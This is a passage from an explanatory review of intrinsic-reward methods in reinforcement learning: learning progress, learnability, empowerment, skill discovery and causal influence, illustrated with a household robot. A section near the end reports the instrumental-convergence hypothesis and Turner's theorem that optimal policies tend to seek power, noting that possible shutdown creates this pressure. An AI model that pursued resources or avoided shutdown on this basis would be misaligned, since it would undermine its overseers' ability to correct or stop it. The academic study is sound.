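$$r = \tau\,[\,1 - P_e(s' \mid s)\,]$$

where $P_e(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that the skill's model gave to the new state $s'$ from the old state $s$, and $\tau$ is a constant. With $\tau = 1$, an event that the model gave a 10% chance earns 0.9, and one that it gave a 95% chance earns 0.05. This is why the reward fades with practice.

The agent kept using the light switch even after the reward for it had faded, because the harder events depended on it. It also learned the complex skills with relatively few rewards, because it already had the simpler skills they build on.

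To see whether this helped with a task, Chentanez and colleagues compared two agents that received a task reward whenever the monkey cried out, one of which also received the intrinsic reward. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent with both rewards learned the 14-step task much more easily than the agent with the task reward alone. But this wasn't strictly a later task, because the task reward was there from the start and the monkey's cry was one of the events that earned intrinsic reward. The experiment shows that simple skills can make a long task learnable when the task's goal is already on the agent's list, but it didn't test a goal missing from the list.

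The playroom reward is also a surprise reward, despite producing mastery, so it would never have faded completely for a faulty light switch.

### Learnability

A simpler score that needs only one window can replace progress. An activity's *learnability* is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's current success rate at it. This score is 0 when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. Learnability is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. It is also half the chance that two attempts end differently, and an agent learns most easily when it can compare an attempt that worked with one that didn't.

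The main advantage of learnability is that it is much easier to estimate than learning progress. Any success rate between 30% and 70% gives a score of at least 0.21, so a rough estimate of $p$ is enough. Learning progress depends on a small difference between two noisy rates. Learnability can also be high for an activity before the agent starts improving at it. If the robot is stuck at 30% success in cracking eggs, its learning progress is zero but its learnability is 0.21, so it keeps practising and may eventually find a better grip.

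However, learnability can't distinguish a difficult activity from a random one. In the kitchen example, the faulty switch scores 0.25 and pouring scores 0.24, so the robot would slightly prefer the switch. Once the robot succeeds at pouring 90% of the time, pouring's score falls to 0.09, while the switch's score stays at 0.25. Learnability therefore makes most sense in games and simulations where failures are mostly due to the agent. Progress is safer where luck plays a large part, provided the agent can make enough attempts to measure it. Researchers have since used both measures to guide language-model agents.

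### Which measure of learning works best?

*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 intrinsic rewards in a deliberately simple setting. Each of the agent's actions produces a number from a different hidden source, and a separate predictor tries to learn that source's average. The agent gets no task reward and must choose actions that keep the error across all the predictors low. The researchers ran each of more than 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings 200 times.

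In the first experiment, one source is constant, two are noisy around a fixed average, and one has a slowly drifting average. A sensible agent samples all of them at first, drops the constant source as soon as it has learned its value, drops the noisy ones a little later, and then spends most of its time tracking the drifting source.

The results depended on how the predictors learned. Each one updates its estimate $\hat c$ after seeing a number $c$ by

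$$\hat c \leftarrow \hat c + \alpha\,(c - \hat c)$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. An obvious reward is the size of this movement, which measures how much the predictor has just learned. But if $\alpha$ stays at 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for a noisy source keeps jumping about and earns roughly 0.08 per sample for ever. With fixed step sizes, the agent accordingly wasted its time on noise.

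Linke and colleagues then let each predictor adjust its own step size, $\alpha$, with a method called Autostep. $\alpha$ stays high when errors keep the same sign, because the estimate is lagging behind, and shrinks when they keep changing sign, because the predictor is reacting to noise. If $\alpha$ falls to 0.001, the noisy source yields a reward of less than 0.001 per sample, and the agent no longer has a reason to go there. The drifting source stays rewarding because it still moves its predictor's estimate.

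With self-adjusting predictors, overall error fell to about half, and the simple reward for movement gave the lowest error, though two others came very close. Its lead was clearer in a harder test with eight sources, including one that occasionally jumped. There it did better than every other reward and better than an agent that sampled all sources equally often. Two of the rewards did worse than equal sampling, so a badly matched intrinsic reward can be worse than none.

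The progress reward in the style of Oudeyer and colleagues did poorly. In the first experiment, it led to sensible behaviour at only one window setting when step sizes were fixed, and at none when the predictors adjusted their own step sizes. One reason is that a predictor tracking a drifting source may be learning all the time without its error falling. The same could happen to a robot slicing food with a knife that is slowly going blunt. Its success rate stays at 80% only because it keeps adjusting its stroke, so its measured learning progress is zero. If it stopped practising for that reason, it would get worse.

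Linke and colleagues conclude that researchers should build better learners and keep the rewards simple. Their results support this in their setting, although some rewards also worked with fixed step sizes after careful tuning. It's less clear whether this extends to skills, because their environment has a single state, each action informs only one predictor, and nothing the agent learns helps it learn anything else. A kitchen robot that gets better at gripping also gets better at pouring, so the change in one estimate would understate the value of its practice.

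### Juggling and cooking

How useful practice is depends on how much it improves the robot's success and how much later tasks depend on that success. Learning progress estimates only the improvement. Suppose the robot has gone from 40% to 60% success at both juggling spoons and cooking rice. The progress reward is 0.2 for each. If 30% of its owner's requests need rice and 0.1% need juggling, the improvement is worth $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ for rice and $0.001 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$ for juggling.

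Rewarding progress is still useful when a robot knows nothing about later tasks, because it discourages the robot from working on locked cupboards or drawers it can already close. It also limits how long the robot spends on a useless activity such as juggling, since the reward stops once the robot can juggle. If the robot collects the reward once per window, the rewards for one activity add up to the robot's latest success rate minus its first, so they can never total more than 1.

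However, the limit applies to each activity separately, so if the list counts forty ways to slam a door as forty activities, they can yield a total reward of up to 40, compared with 1 for cooking rice. A list that is too coarse can hide progress. If all cooking on the stove counts as one activity, a robot that fries and boils equally often shows no progress when it gets 20 points better at frying and 20 points worse at boiling.

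A reward for progress can also fail to distinguish a difficult activity from an impossible one. If a robot has failed a thousand times to make tea and a thousand times to open a locked cupboard, its success rate at both has stayed at 0%. It might succeed at making tea after learning to fill the kettle, but a reward for progress at tea gives it no reason to try again. It will discover that it can now make tea only if filling the kettle is also on its list of activities and it occasionally retries those that looked hopeless.

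A designer can supply a better list, but then the designer has made much of the choice about what is worth learning. The playroom's designers chose light and sound, and Teacher-Student starts from predefined tasks. The AIBO came closest to finding its own activities, but it did so by dividing up a space of five movement settings and three yes-or-no sensors, which registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth or detected something swinging in front of it. None of these sensors registered spilling, so the robot could not have earned a reward for learning not to spill a cup of water.

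## Rewarding control: seek states and skills that let you cause many outcomes

A control reward depends on how many different results the robot could bring about from its current state, and how reliably. It can therefore continue after the robot has mastered every activity on its list, when a reward for learning progress stops. It also doesn't need a list of activities, because the robot's sensors determine which results count as different. The reward is highest where the robot's choices most affect what it will sense.

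The best-known control reward is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), motivate it with the board game Othello, where strategy improved sharply once players discovered mobility, the number of moves open to them. Having more moves is better on average, even for a player who doesn't yet know which one to make. Money is similarly useful before you know what you will need to buy. A household robot waiting for its first request is in much the same position, because it doesn't yet know what it will be asked to do.

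### Counting the outcomes

Klyubin and colleagues treat the robot's surroundings as a communication channel. The robot puts in a sequence of $n$ actions and gets out a sensor reading $n$ steps later. Its empowerment in a state $s$ is the most information that the reading can carry about the sequence:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n \mid S_0 = s)$$

We calculate this by adjusting the probability of each sequence to maximize the mutual information between the sequence and the final reading $S_n$.

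*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second paper from the same year, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, considers an agent on a square grid. The agent senses its own position and can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In the open, the five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In the corner of a room, walls block two of the moves, which then have the same result as staying put. Only three outcomes remain, so its empowerment is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. On a conveyor belt that carries the agent to the same cell whatever it does, there is only one outcome, so its empowerment is 0.

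The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent picks its five actions with equal probability, it stays in the corner 60% of the time, and the mutual information is only 1.37 bits. Blahut's standard algorithm repeatedly gives more weight to actions whose results differ most from the average. In the corner, this shifts probability towards the two moves that work until the agent ends up in each of the three cells a third of the time, which gives the full 1.58 bits.

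If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. Randomness lowers it because the same action can lead to different readings, so a reading carries less information about what the agent chose.

### How far ahead to look

The number of steps, $n$, is the *horizon*. On an open grid, the agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps, or 13 cells in two steps and 61 in five.

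Klyubin and colleagues placed a box on this grid and calculated the agent's five-step empowerment around it. Far from the box, it was $\log_2 61 = 5.93$ bits. Next to a box that wouldn't move, it fell to as little as 5.86 bits because the box blocked some routes. If the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent could then bring about some 220 combinations of positions instead of 61. Both results came from the same formula, with no added bonus for movable objects.

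They also calculated empowerment in a 10 × 10 maze. With a ten-step horizon, it ranged from 4.50 bits (about 23 reachable cells) in the worst cells to 6.41 bits (about 85) in the best. The best cells were roughly those with the shortest average distance to all the others, so an agent that may have to go anywhere should wait there. Empowerment can also reflect danger. Once a predator eats the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero.

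Over a short horizon, the robot can move its arm about as freely near the kettle as anywhere else, and only over a longer one does its ability to boil water there count. But exact calculation soon becomes infeasible as the horizon grows, because five actions give 3,125 sequences of length 5 and about 6 billion of length 14. A longer horizon can also remove the differences between places. Once the agent has enough steps to get from any of the maze's 100 cells to any other, every cell has an empowerment of $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

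Empowerment also depends on what the agent senses. When Klyubin and colleagues let the agent push the box but not perceive it, empowerment was the same everywhere on the grid. A robot that can't sense spilled water therefore gets no credit for controlling spills, just as the AIBO could get none for learning about them. Empowerment can also reward useless control. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' examples, an animal lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Empowerment favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

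### Plans that can't react, and control that goes unused

In the original definition, the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance. This can badly underestimate what a real robot can do. Suppose water comes out of a tap hot or cold at random, and a lever switches it from one to the other. If the robot must decide beforehand whether to pull the lever, the water is equally likely to end up hot or cold either way, so the robot's empowerment over the temperature is 0. A robot that feels the water first can follow the rule "pull the lever if the water is cold", which always produces hot water, or the rule "pull the lever if the water is hot", which always produces cold water. Being able to choose between these rules gives it 1 bit of control.

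Newer work therefore replaces fixed sequences of actions with policies that react. The quantity is otherwise the same, but it now measures how much a later reading reveals about which policy the agent was following rather than which sequence of actions it took.

An agent may also have more control available than it uses. *Potential empowerment*, the quantity Klyubin and colleagues defined, is the most control available from a state. *Effective empowerment* is the control that a given set of behaviours exerts from that state. On the open grid, the potential empowerment for one step is 2.32 bits. An agent that always goes north has an effective empowerment of 0 bits, and one that goes north or stays put with equal probability has 1 bit.

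*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between having control and exercising it with a hiker on a mountaintop. Trails lead down on every side, so the hiker has high potential empowerment and can keep it by staying there. Walking down a trail exercises that control but may also use it up, since climbing back is harder. A general robot needs to be good at both gaining control and exercising it. If it only seeks potential empowerment, it may stand at the kitchen worktop all day with every utensil in reach and use none of them. A robot that only learns to exercise control from where it was switched on, such as a hallway, may learn many skills there but none that are useful in the kitchen.

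### Learning skills by guessing labels

*Skill discovery* is a way to learn behaviours with high effective empowerment without going through every possible sequence. The usual algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a label $z$ at random, such as a number from 1 to 4.
2. Let the policy act for a while. It receives the label along with the state, so it can behave differently for each label.
3. Give the outcome $s_+$ to a classifier, a program that learns to guess which label the policy had received.
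4. Reward the policy with $\log_2 \frac{q(z \mid s_+)}{p(z)}$, where $q(z \mid s_+)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing it.

With four equally likely labels, the policy at first behaves about the same way for each. The classifier can do no better than 25%, so the reward is $\log_2(0.25/0.25) = 0$. Then, by chance, the robot ends up near the sink slightly more often when the label is 1. The classifier learns this and gives label 1 a higher probability whenever the robot is near the sink. The policy now gets more reward for going to the sink under label 1 and elsewhere under the others, which makes the labels even easier to tell apart. If all goes well, each label eventually has its own destination, the classifier is always right, and the reward is $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ bits. Each label then selects a skill that the robot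 can repeat.

The average reward can't exceed the mutual information between the label and the outcome. For a fixed starting state, we can split the mutual information into two parts:

$$I(Z;S_+) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{q(z \mid s_+)}{p(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid s_+)\,\|\,q(z \mid s_+)\big)\right]$$

The first part is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the classifier's probabilities $q$ are from the true ones, $p(z \mid s_+)$. It is zero for a perfect classifier and positive for any other, so the average reward is a *lower bound* on the mutual information. For example, if four equally likely skills always lead to four different places but the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 70%, the reward is $\log_2(0.7/0.25) = 1.49$ bits and the divergence is 0.51 bits, which add up to the true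 mutual information of 2 bits.

A high average reward is trustworthy as long as the average is accurate, because a bad classifier can only make the skills look worse than they are. A low average is harder to interpret because the skills may be hard to tell apart, the classifier may be poor, or the robot may have too few labels. Four labels can carry at most 2 bits, even if the robot could reach a thousand places.

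The bound concerns how distinguishable skills are, which is very different from how useful they are. Forty distinguishable ways of slamming a door score up to $\log_2 40 = 5.3$ bits, while being able to make a cup of tea or leave the cup empty scores 1 bit. Proofs about how well this approach prepares an agent for unknown tasks depend on strong assumptions about those tasks.

### Finding places from which many skills work

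Skill discovery usually starts from the same or nearly the same state each time and doesn't reward the agent for finding a better one. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a reward. If a classifier can tell apart many skills that start from a given state, that state must have high potential empowerment. The paper's system, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), uses the quality of the skills to reward a second policy that searches for good starting states.

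In each episode, the first policy, which seeks potential empowerment, acts for 100 steps. The program then records the current state, draws a skill at random and switches to the second policy, which carries out that skill for the rest of the episode. The classifier learns to identify the skill from the recorded state and a later one. The first policy's reward for being in a state is the average expected reward of eight randomly drawn skills started from that state. Because the agent practises its skills in states that the first policy reaches, it has estimates of empowerment where it needs them.

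The skills in SEE are directions in an abstract space instead of numbered labels. A network maps each state to a point in this space, and the classifier checks whether the agent has moved in the skill's direction. When positions are continuous, Ji and colleagues also add random noise to the classifier's inputs. Without the noise, a robot with perfect sensors could earn an enormous reward by moving one finger to a thousand slightly different positions, because each would count as a separate outcome.

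They tested SEE in four settings. In each, they chose which variables the agent should gain control over, although its policies could see everything.

| Setting | Control over | Where the first policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: a simulated four-legged robot in a walled arena | All 42 state variables | The centre of the arena | Spread out in different directions |
| AntSoccer: the same robot with a ball | The ball's position | The ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
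| BuilderBench: a gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions | Behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic: a fast version of the survival game Crafter | The 12 numbers in the inventory | Towards states with more materials and tools | Mine, craft tools and build |

The first two rows differ mainly in which variables the agent was rewarded for controlling. An agent rewarded for controlling its whole state went to the middle of the arena and ignored the ball, while one rewarded for controlling the ball went straight to it.

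In the first three settings, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two older methods for maximising potential empowerment. VIM learns to predict which sequence of actions led from one state to another, and LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the world in which empowerment has an exact formula. Both work with fixed sequences of actions. In Ant, both barely moved and neither went to the centre. In AntSoccer, neither reached the ball consistently, and when LatentGCE did, it kicked the ball into a corner, where it could do little more with it. In BuilderBench, both disturbed the cubes but didn't stay near them.

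Ji and colleagues had to rebuild both older methods because neither has complete public code. Their version of LatentGCE correctly favoured an upright pendulum and the centre of a box in two simple tests, which suggests that it works and that it fails in the larger settings because of their size. Their version of VIM also failed the simple tests, as VIM had in earlier work, so outperforming it is weaker evidence for their new method.

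#### What the agents did in Crafter

In Crafter, an agent gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights off zombies and skeletons. The game's designers defined 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. SEE's agents got no reward for these, but after a billion steps of practice they unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode. The best earlier method with intrinsic rewards reached about 5.5.

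That figure of 5.5 comes from a separate paper that shares two authors with SEE, and the comparison isn't quite even because SEE's official step count leaves out some simulation. To train its classifier, SEE also tried out skills from copies of states it had reached. This took another 0.9 simulated steps for each counted step, so a billion steps of practice needed almost 1.9 billion steps of simulation.

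The bigger qualification is that Ji and colleagues defined control over the inventory only. This was sensible, because if health and hunger had counted, the agent would have earned reward for being able to set them to many different values, including by hurting itself. But the inventory records materials and tools, and many of the achievements are for collecting materials and making tools. The playroom's designers made a similar choice with light and sound. The agents did work out how to fill the inventory, which takes long sequences of actions, but they didn't have to discover that the inventory mattered.

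Besides collecting things, agents early in training enclosed themselves in "houses" made of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. They also learned to dodge and kill enemies, as one would expect if death reduces empowerment to zero. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not the more complex crafting, so the control reward did more than keep the agent alive. The houses are selected examples, though, and Ji and colleagues don't report how often agents built them.

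#### Which parts of the method mattered

Ji and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of SEE. Without the switch, both policies always started from the same place. The agents still learned meaningful skills there, but the first policy no longer reached the centre of the arena in Ant or stayed near the cubes in BuilderBench, and it unlocked few achievements in Crafter. This supports their main idea that an agent has to practise skills in a place to find out how much control it has there.

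A more flexible classifier made the agent perform worse. In AntSoccer, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 for the standard version. In Ant, the same change produced higher estimates of empowerment even though the agent behaved worse. The flexible classifier could tell skills apart by tiny differences in movement, so larger differences earned the agent little extra reward.

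Another test concerned what the classifier may learn from the starting state. The mutual information between a skill and a pair of states has two parts:

$$I(Z;S_0,S_+) = I(Z;S_0) + I(Z;S_+ \mid S_0)$$

Only the second part is empowerment. The first part is positive if the starting state already reveals the skill to the classifier, for example because the robot is halfway to the sink. By default, SEE uses the whole sum in the three continuous settings and only the second part in Crafter. Using only the second part in Ant led the classifier to overfit, and the agent got a high score for movements that hardly mattered. Using the whole sum in Crafter made the estimated empowerment collapse, but the agents still unlocked many achievements.

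The most awkward result is that SEE's agents did best when it had no valid estimate of empowerment. SEE starts with a simplified reward that encourages exploration, then gradually adds a correction that turns it into a proper lower bound on mutual information. Agents trained entirely without the correction unlocked more than 9 achievements, the most of any version. Agents trained with the full correction from the start unlocked far fewer.

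*Scaling Empowered Agents* therefore shows that a method inspired by empowerment can produce rich behaviour in a fairly complicated world. It is weaker evidence that high empowerment causes the rich behaviour, since the version with the most achievements didn't measure empowerment. The researchers also didn't give the trained agents a later task, so the number of achievements is the only indication of how useful the skills might be.

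### Control over one object

A robot always has a great deal of control over its own arm. If the arm counts, waving it about can be worth more than moving a saucepan. The ball-only version of AntSoccer avoids this by counting only the effects on one object, an approach that Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, had already tried with a simpler measure. Their *causal action influence* on object $j$ is

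$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j;\,A \mid S = s)$$

where $S'_j$ is the object's state one step later and $A$ is an action chosen at random, with every action equally likely. A jar across the room has a score of 0, since nothing the robot does in the next step can affect it. If the gripper is next to the jar and half of its possible actions would knock it over, the score is 1 bit. If only one action in eight would, it is 0.54 bits. Empowerment over the same object for one step is at least as high, because it uses the best probabilities for the actions instead of equal ones. Causal action influence is easier to compute for the same reason.

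To estimate how much an agent's actions affect an object, Seitzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict where the object will be after each possible action, and how uncertain that prediction is. The program draws 64 random actions and computes a score from how much the 64 predictions differ from their average. An object that moves unpredictably by itself doesn't raise the score, because the predictions are equally uncertain for every action.

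In a simulation of a robot arm that picks up and places an object, this had an average precision of 0.96 at identifying the states in which the arm could affect the object. A score of 1 would mean that it ranked every state with influence above every state without. A detector that used the simulator's record of contacts scored 0.77, partly because an arm can be in a position to touch an object without touching it.

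The measure depends on the situation, not the action, so a gripper beside the jar earns the reward even while it is moving away. When Seitzer and colleagues trained the arm on this reward alone, it had learned after 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air, even though it could also have earned reward by hovering nearby. A likely reason is that an object in the gripper moves with almost everything the arm does.

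They also gave the agent a task reward for moving the object to a target, with and without the influence reward as a bonus. With a bonus of the right size, the agent reached 60% success four times faster than without one. If the bonus was too large, it outweighed the task reward. When they also used influence to choose exploratory actions and to decide which past episodes the agent should learn from, the agent reached 95% success within 3,000 episodes.

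These are large gains, but the researchers told the agent which object to influence, and it was the one the task was about. A kitchen robot that doesn't know its later tasks has hundreds of objects to choose from. The method also needs somebody to divide the scene into objects first and assumes that the robot can observe the full state. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right objects in raw camera images is an open problem. *CAIMAN* (2025) uses the same measure to reward robots that must walk as well as move objects.

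Rewarding control over an object also gives a robot a reason to pick up tools. In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi define *object empowerment*, which counts only the different states that the agent can bring about in one object. They calculate it separately for actions with the agent's body and with a tool. If the agent could move a can to either of two places with three pushes, its object empowerment would be 1 bit. If a picking tool let it move the can to any of eight places in the same number of steps, its object empowerment would be 3 bits, so the tool would be worth fetching.

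In one grid world, an agent has to get a can into a waste bin. The shortest solution takes 15 steps and starts with the agent moving away from the can to fetch the picker. An agent rewarded only for approaching the can would have to give up some reward to do this. Object empowerment can rank the picker above bare hands without the bin being specified as the goal, although someone still has to choose the can as the object to control.

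### Is gaining control the same as learning causes?

Gopnik, in *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* (2024), gives a more general reason to expect control rewards to pick out useful activities. She starts from the interventionist account of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. An agent that seeks empowerment looks for actions whose results change when it varies them, so it is looking for causes it can use. A child who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to get a toy that is out of reach. Gopnik therefore expects empowerment to find the causal relations most likely to be useful for many future goals.

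She makes the stronger claim that an agent with a more accurate causal model necessarily has more empowerment, and that one with more empowerment necessarily comes to have a more accurate causal model, at least implicitly. She also points out that people can increase their control by changing the world as well as by learning about it. For example, the engineers who designed the accelerator pedal created a new causal relation between the pedal's position and the car's speed, which gave drivers a new way to control the car.

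The first half of the stronger claim can't be true of potential empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it. An agent in the corner of the grid has 1.58 bits whether or not it knows that two of its moves will work. Learning can raise only its effective empowerment, or its own estimate of what it could do. Even then, some knowledge may not help. Gopnik says that the moon causes the tides in the sense that the tides would change if we could move the moon. That may be enough to defend the definition of a cause, but learning that the moon causes the tides gives nobody control over them. A sailor who knows the tides does gain control over something else, because they can choose a better time to leave.

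The second half is more plausible, because it is hard to cause many different outcomes reliably without learning something about cause and effect. But the agent learns only about the causes that affect its control. In Viteri and colleagues' invented world, the agent with the most empowerment played with the display and never found out whether the alarm would ring. Similarly, a household robot could learn exactly how each knob changes the flame and know nothing about the gas leak behind the cooker.

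Some evidence suggests that people pay attention to control when they investigate causes. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, found that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable and how variable the effects of their interventions are. For a robot, Gopnik's argument is most convincing when the useful causes are things it can act on, such as taps, lids and switches. The argument gives much less reason to expect the robot to learn about things it can only observe, such as milk going off, even though its owner may ask it to throw out the milk in time.

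## What is proved about control and unknown tasks

Most arguments for control rewards assume that control helps with almost any goal. The hypothesis of *instrumental convergence*, which Omohundro and Bostrom proposed for highly intelligent agents, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying intact and acquiring resources. A robot needs a charged battery, a working gripper and a way into the kitchen whether it is going to make tea or clean the oven. If nearly all goals share needs like these, a robot that has no goal yet could prepare by securing them first.

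Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Suppose a robot in a corridor can go left, to a single room where it will stay, or right, to a junction where it can choose between two other rooms. Whenever the rewards for the three rooms make left the best choice, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right makes right the best choice. So right is best for at least half of all possible rewards. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, right is best two-thirds of the time.

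The proof needs a symmetry. The swap works only if the options on the right include a copy of those on the left. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), points out that many environments automatically have such symmetries if somebody could shut the agent down or destroy it.

This theorem applies to an agent that already knows its reward and acts optimally, so it doesn't cover what an agent should practise before it knows its reward. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. If the left room is the kitchen and the rooms on the right are a boiler cupboard and an empty garage, left may be the best choice for nearly every request a real owner makes.

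### Policies as points

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, studied the skills that an agent learns before it has a task. They describe each policy by its *state distribution* $\rho$, the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. If a task gives a reward $r(s)$ in state $s$, the policy's average reward is

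$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)$$

The average reward is the expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so the policy with the highest average reward also has the highest expected return. Two policies with the same state distribution have the same expected return on every task whose reward depends only on the state.

With three states, each policy is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for spending all the time in one state. The environment makes some points impossible, and the possible ones form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners. It has no dents, because a robot can choose between any two possible policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start, which on average gives a point on the line between them.

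Average reward changes at a constant rate along any straight line through this shape, so at least one corner always has the highest average reward. Every corner is also the best point for some reward. An agent with one skill for each corner could therefore do any such task perfectly by trying each skill and keeping the best. Eysenbach and colleagues know of no practical algorithm that finds all the corners.

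### A skill that never gets learned

Skill discovery, in methods such as that of *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), looks for skills that an observer can tell apart by the states they visit. The mutual information between skills and states is

$$I(S;Z) = \sum_z p(z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_z \,\|\, \bar\rho)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of using skill $z$, $\rho_z$ is its state distribution, and $\bar\rho$ is the average over all skills. The Kullback–Leibler divergence again measures how far apart two distributions are. The agent can increase the sum by giving more weight to policies far from the average. At the maximum, every skill with any weight is equally far from the average, and no other policy is further away.

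Suppose an agent has three actions, each of which leads to one of three states, where it then stays. We can leave out the starting state.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Distance from the average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.447 bits |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.447 bits |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.064 bits |

If A and B are equally likely, their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The distance of C from this average is

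$$0.4\log_2\tfrac{0.4}{0.45} + 0.4\log_2\tfrac{0.4}{0.45} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.064$$

C is much closer to the average than A and B are, so it gets no weight. If the agent used all three policies equally often, the mutual information would fall from 0.447 to 0.311 bits.

Yet C is the best policy for a task that rewards only state three, because it reaches that state 20% of the time, compared with 10% for A and B. If state three is a cup of tea and the other two are different kinds of spill, the agent has learned to produce each spill and discarded its best policy for making tea.

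More labels wouldn't help, since the agent would only learn copies of A and B. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it learns at most as many distinct skills as there are states, unless an unusual number of corners lie at exactly the same distance from the average. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With 4 actions and 10 states, there can be about a million corners, but the agent would learn at most 10 skills.

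Two obvious fixes also fail in general. If the agent may distinguish skills by their actions as well as by the states they visit, it can still miss corners, and in one example it found 3 of the 6. If it learns a separate policy for each combination of state and action, it can still lack an optimal policy for some tasks. In another example, none of the policies was optimal for a task that rewarded being in either of two states.

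The skills that the agent does learn are all corners, so each is optimal for some task. This is a very weak guarantee against false alarms, because there may be no owner who wants that task done. For example, one particular way of slamming a door is optimal for an owner who wants exactly that slam.

### The best starting point for the worst task

An agent doesn't have to choose from a fixed set of skills. It can start from what it has learned and adapt once it knows the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that maximising mutual information gives the best starting point for one form of adaptation:

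$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\underbrace{\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]}_{\text{regret}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big] = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

The agent picks a starting distribution $\rho$, and then an adversary picks the reward $r$ that will make the agent's loss largest. The agent adapts by moving to a new distribution $\rho^*$. Its loss is the distance it moves plus its *regret*, which is how far its average reward falls short of that of the best possible distribution $\rho^+$. The best starting point is the average state distribution of the skills, which the agent can produce by drawing a skill at random and following it.

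To see why, suppose the agent always moves all the way to the best policy. It then has no regret, and its only penalty is the distance it moves, so the penalty need never exceed the distance to the furthest policy. The adversary can always find a reward that makes the penalty that large. The agent should therefore start where the furthest policy is as close as possible. Maximising mutual information finds this point, by a standard result in information theory.

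In our example, an agent that starts from the average of A and B needs at most 0.447 bits to adapt. An agent that starts from C could need 0.5 bits, and one that starts from A could need 2.1 bits if the task requires B. The agent's failure to learn C also looks less serious, because adapting from the average to C takes only 0.064 bits.

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that can represent every possible policy. The most doubtful assumption is that the agent adapts by moving directly from one state distribution to another, without having to collect data or work out which movements will produce the new distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues call this somewhat unrealistic. Raising the chance of a cup of tea from 10% to 20% counts as 0.064 bits of adaptation, whether the robot needs one small adjustment or a thousand attempts.

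Preparing for the worst reward may also be too cautious. In the example, one of the worst rewards is 0.83 in state one and -2.17 in state two. An adversary would choose this reward because of where the agent starts, but most owners choose tasks without knowing what is hard for their robot to learn.

### Two ways for a state to be central

A robot may also be able to choose where to wait for its task. In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues extend the same geometry to compare states. Each state has its own polytope of state distributions that the agent can reach from there. They prove that the potential empowerment of a state $s_0$ is the radius of that shape:

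$$\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s_0) = \min_{q}\,\max_{\rho \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho \,\|\, q)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ is the set of reachable distributions and $q$ is its centre. The effective empowerment of a set of skills is their average distance from their mean, so it can't be larger than this radius. The result holds for an agent that observes the full state and has skills that can react to it. Outcomes are measured after a random number of steps, and the discount factor sets how large that number usually is.

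In the example with A, B and C, the radius is 0.447 bits. A state with three actions that each reliably led to a different place would have a radius of 1.58 bits, so an agent that maximised potential empowerment would prefer to wait in that state.

A state that is central in this sense may not be in the middle of the room. Ji and colleagues put an agent in a small grid with a key at the top of a hallway. The agent needed the key to enter the areas on either side. The agent that maximised potential empowerment first fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid, because it had the widest choice of places to go from there.

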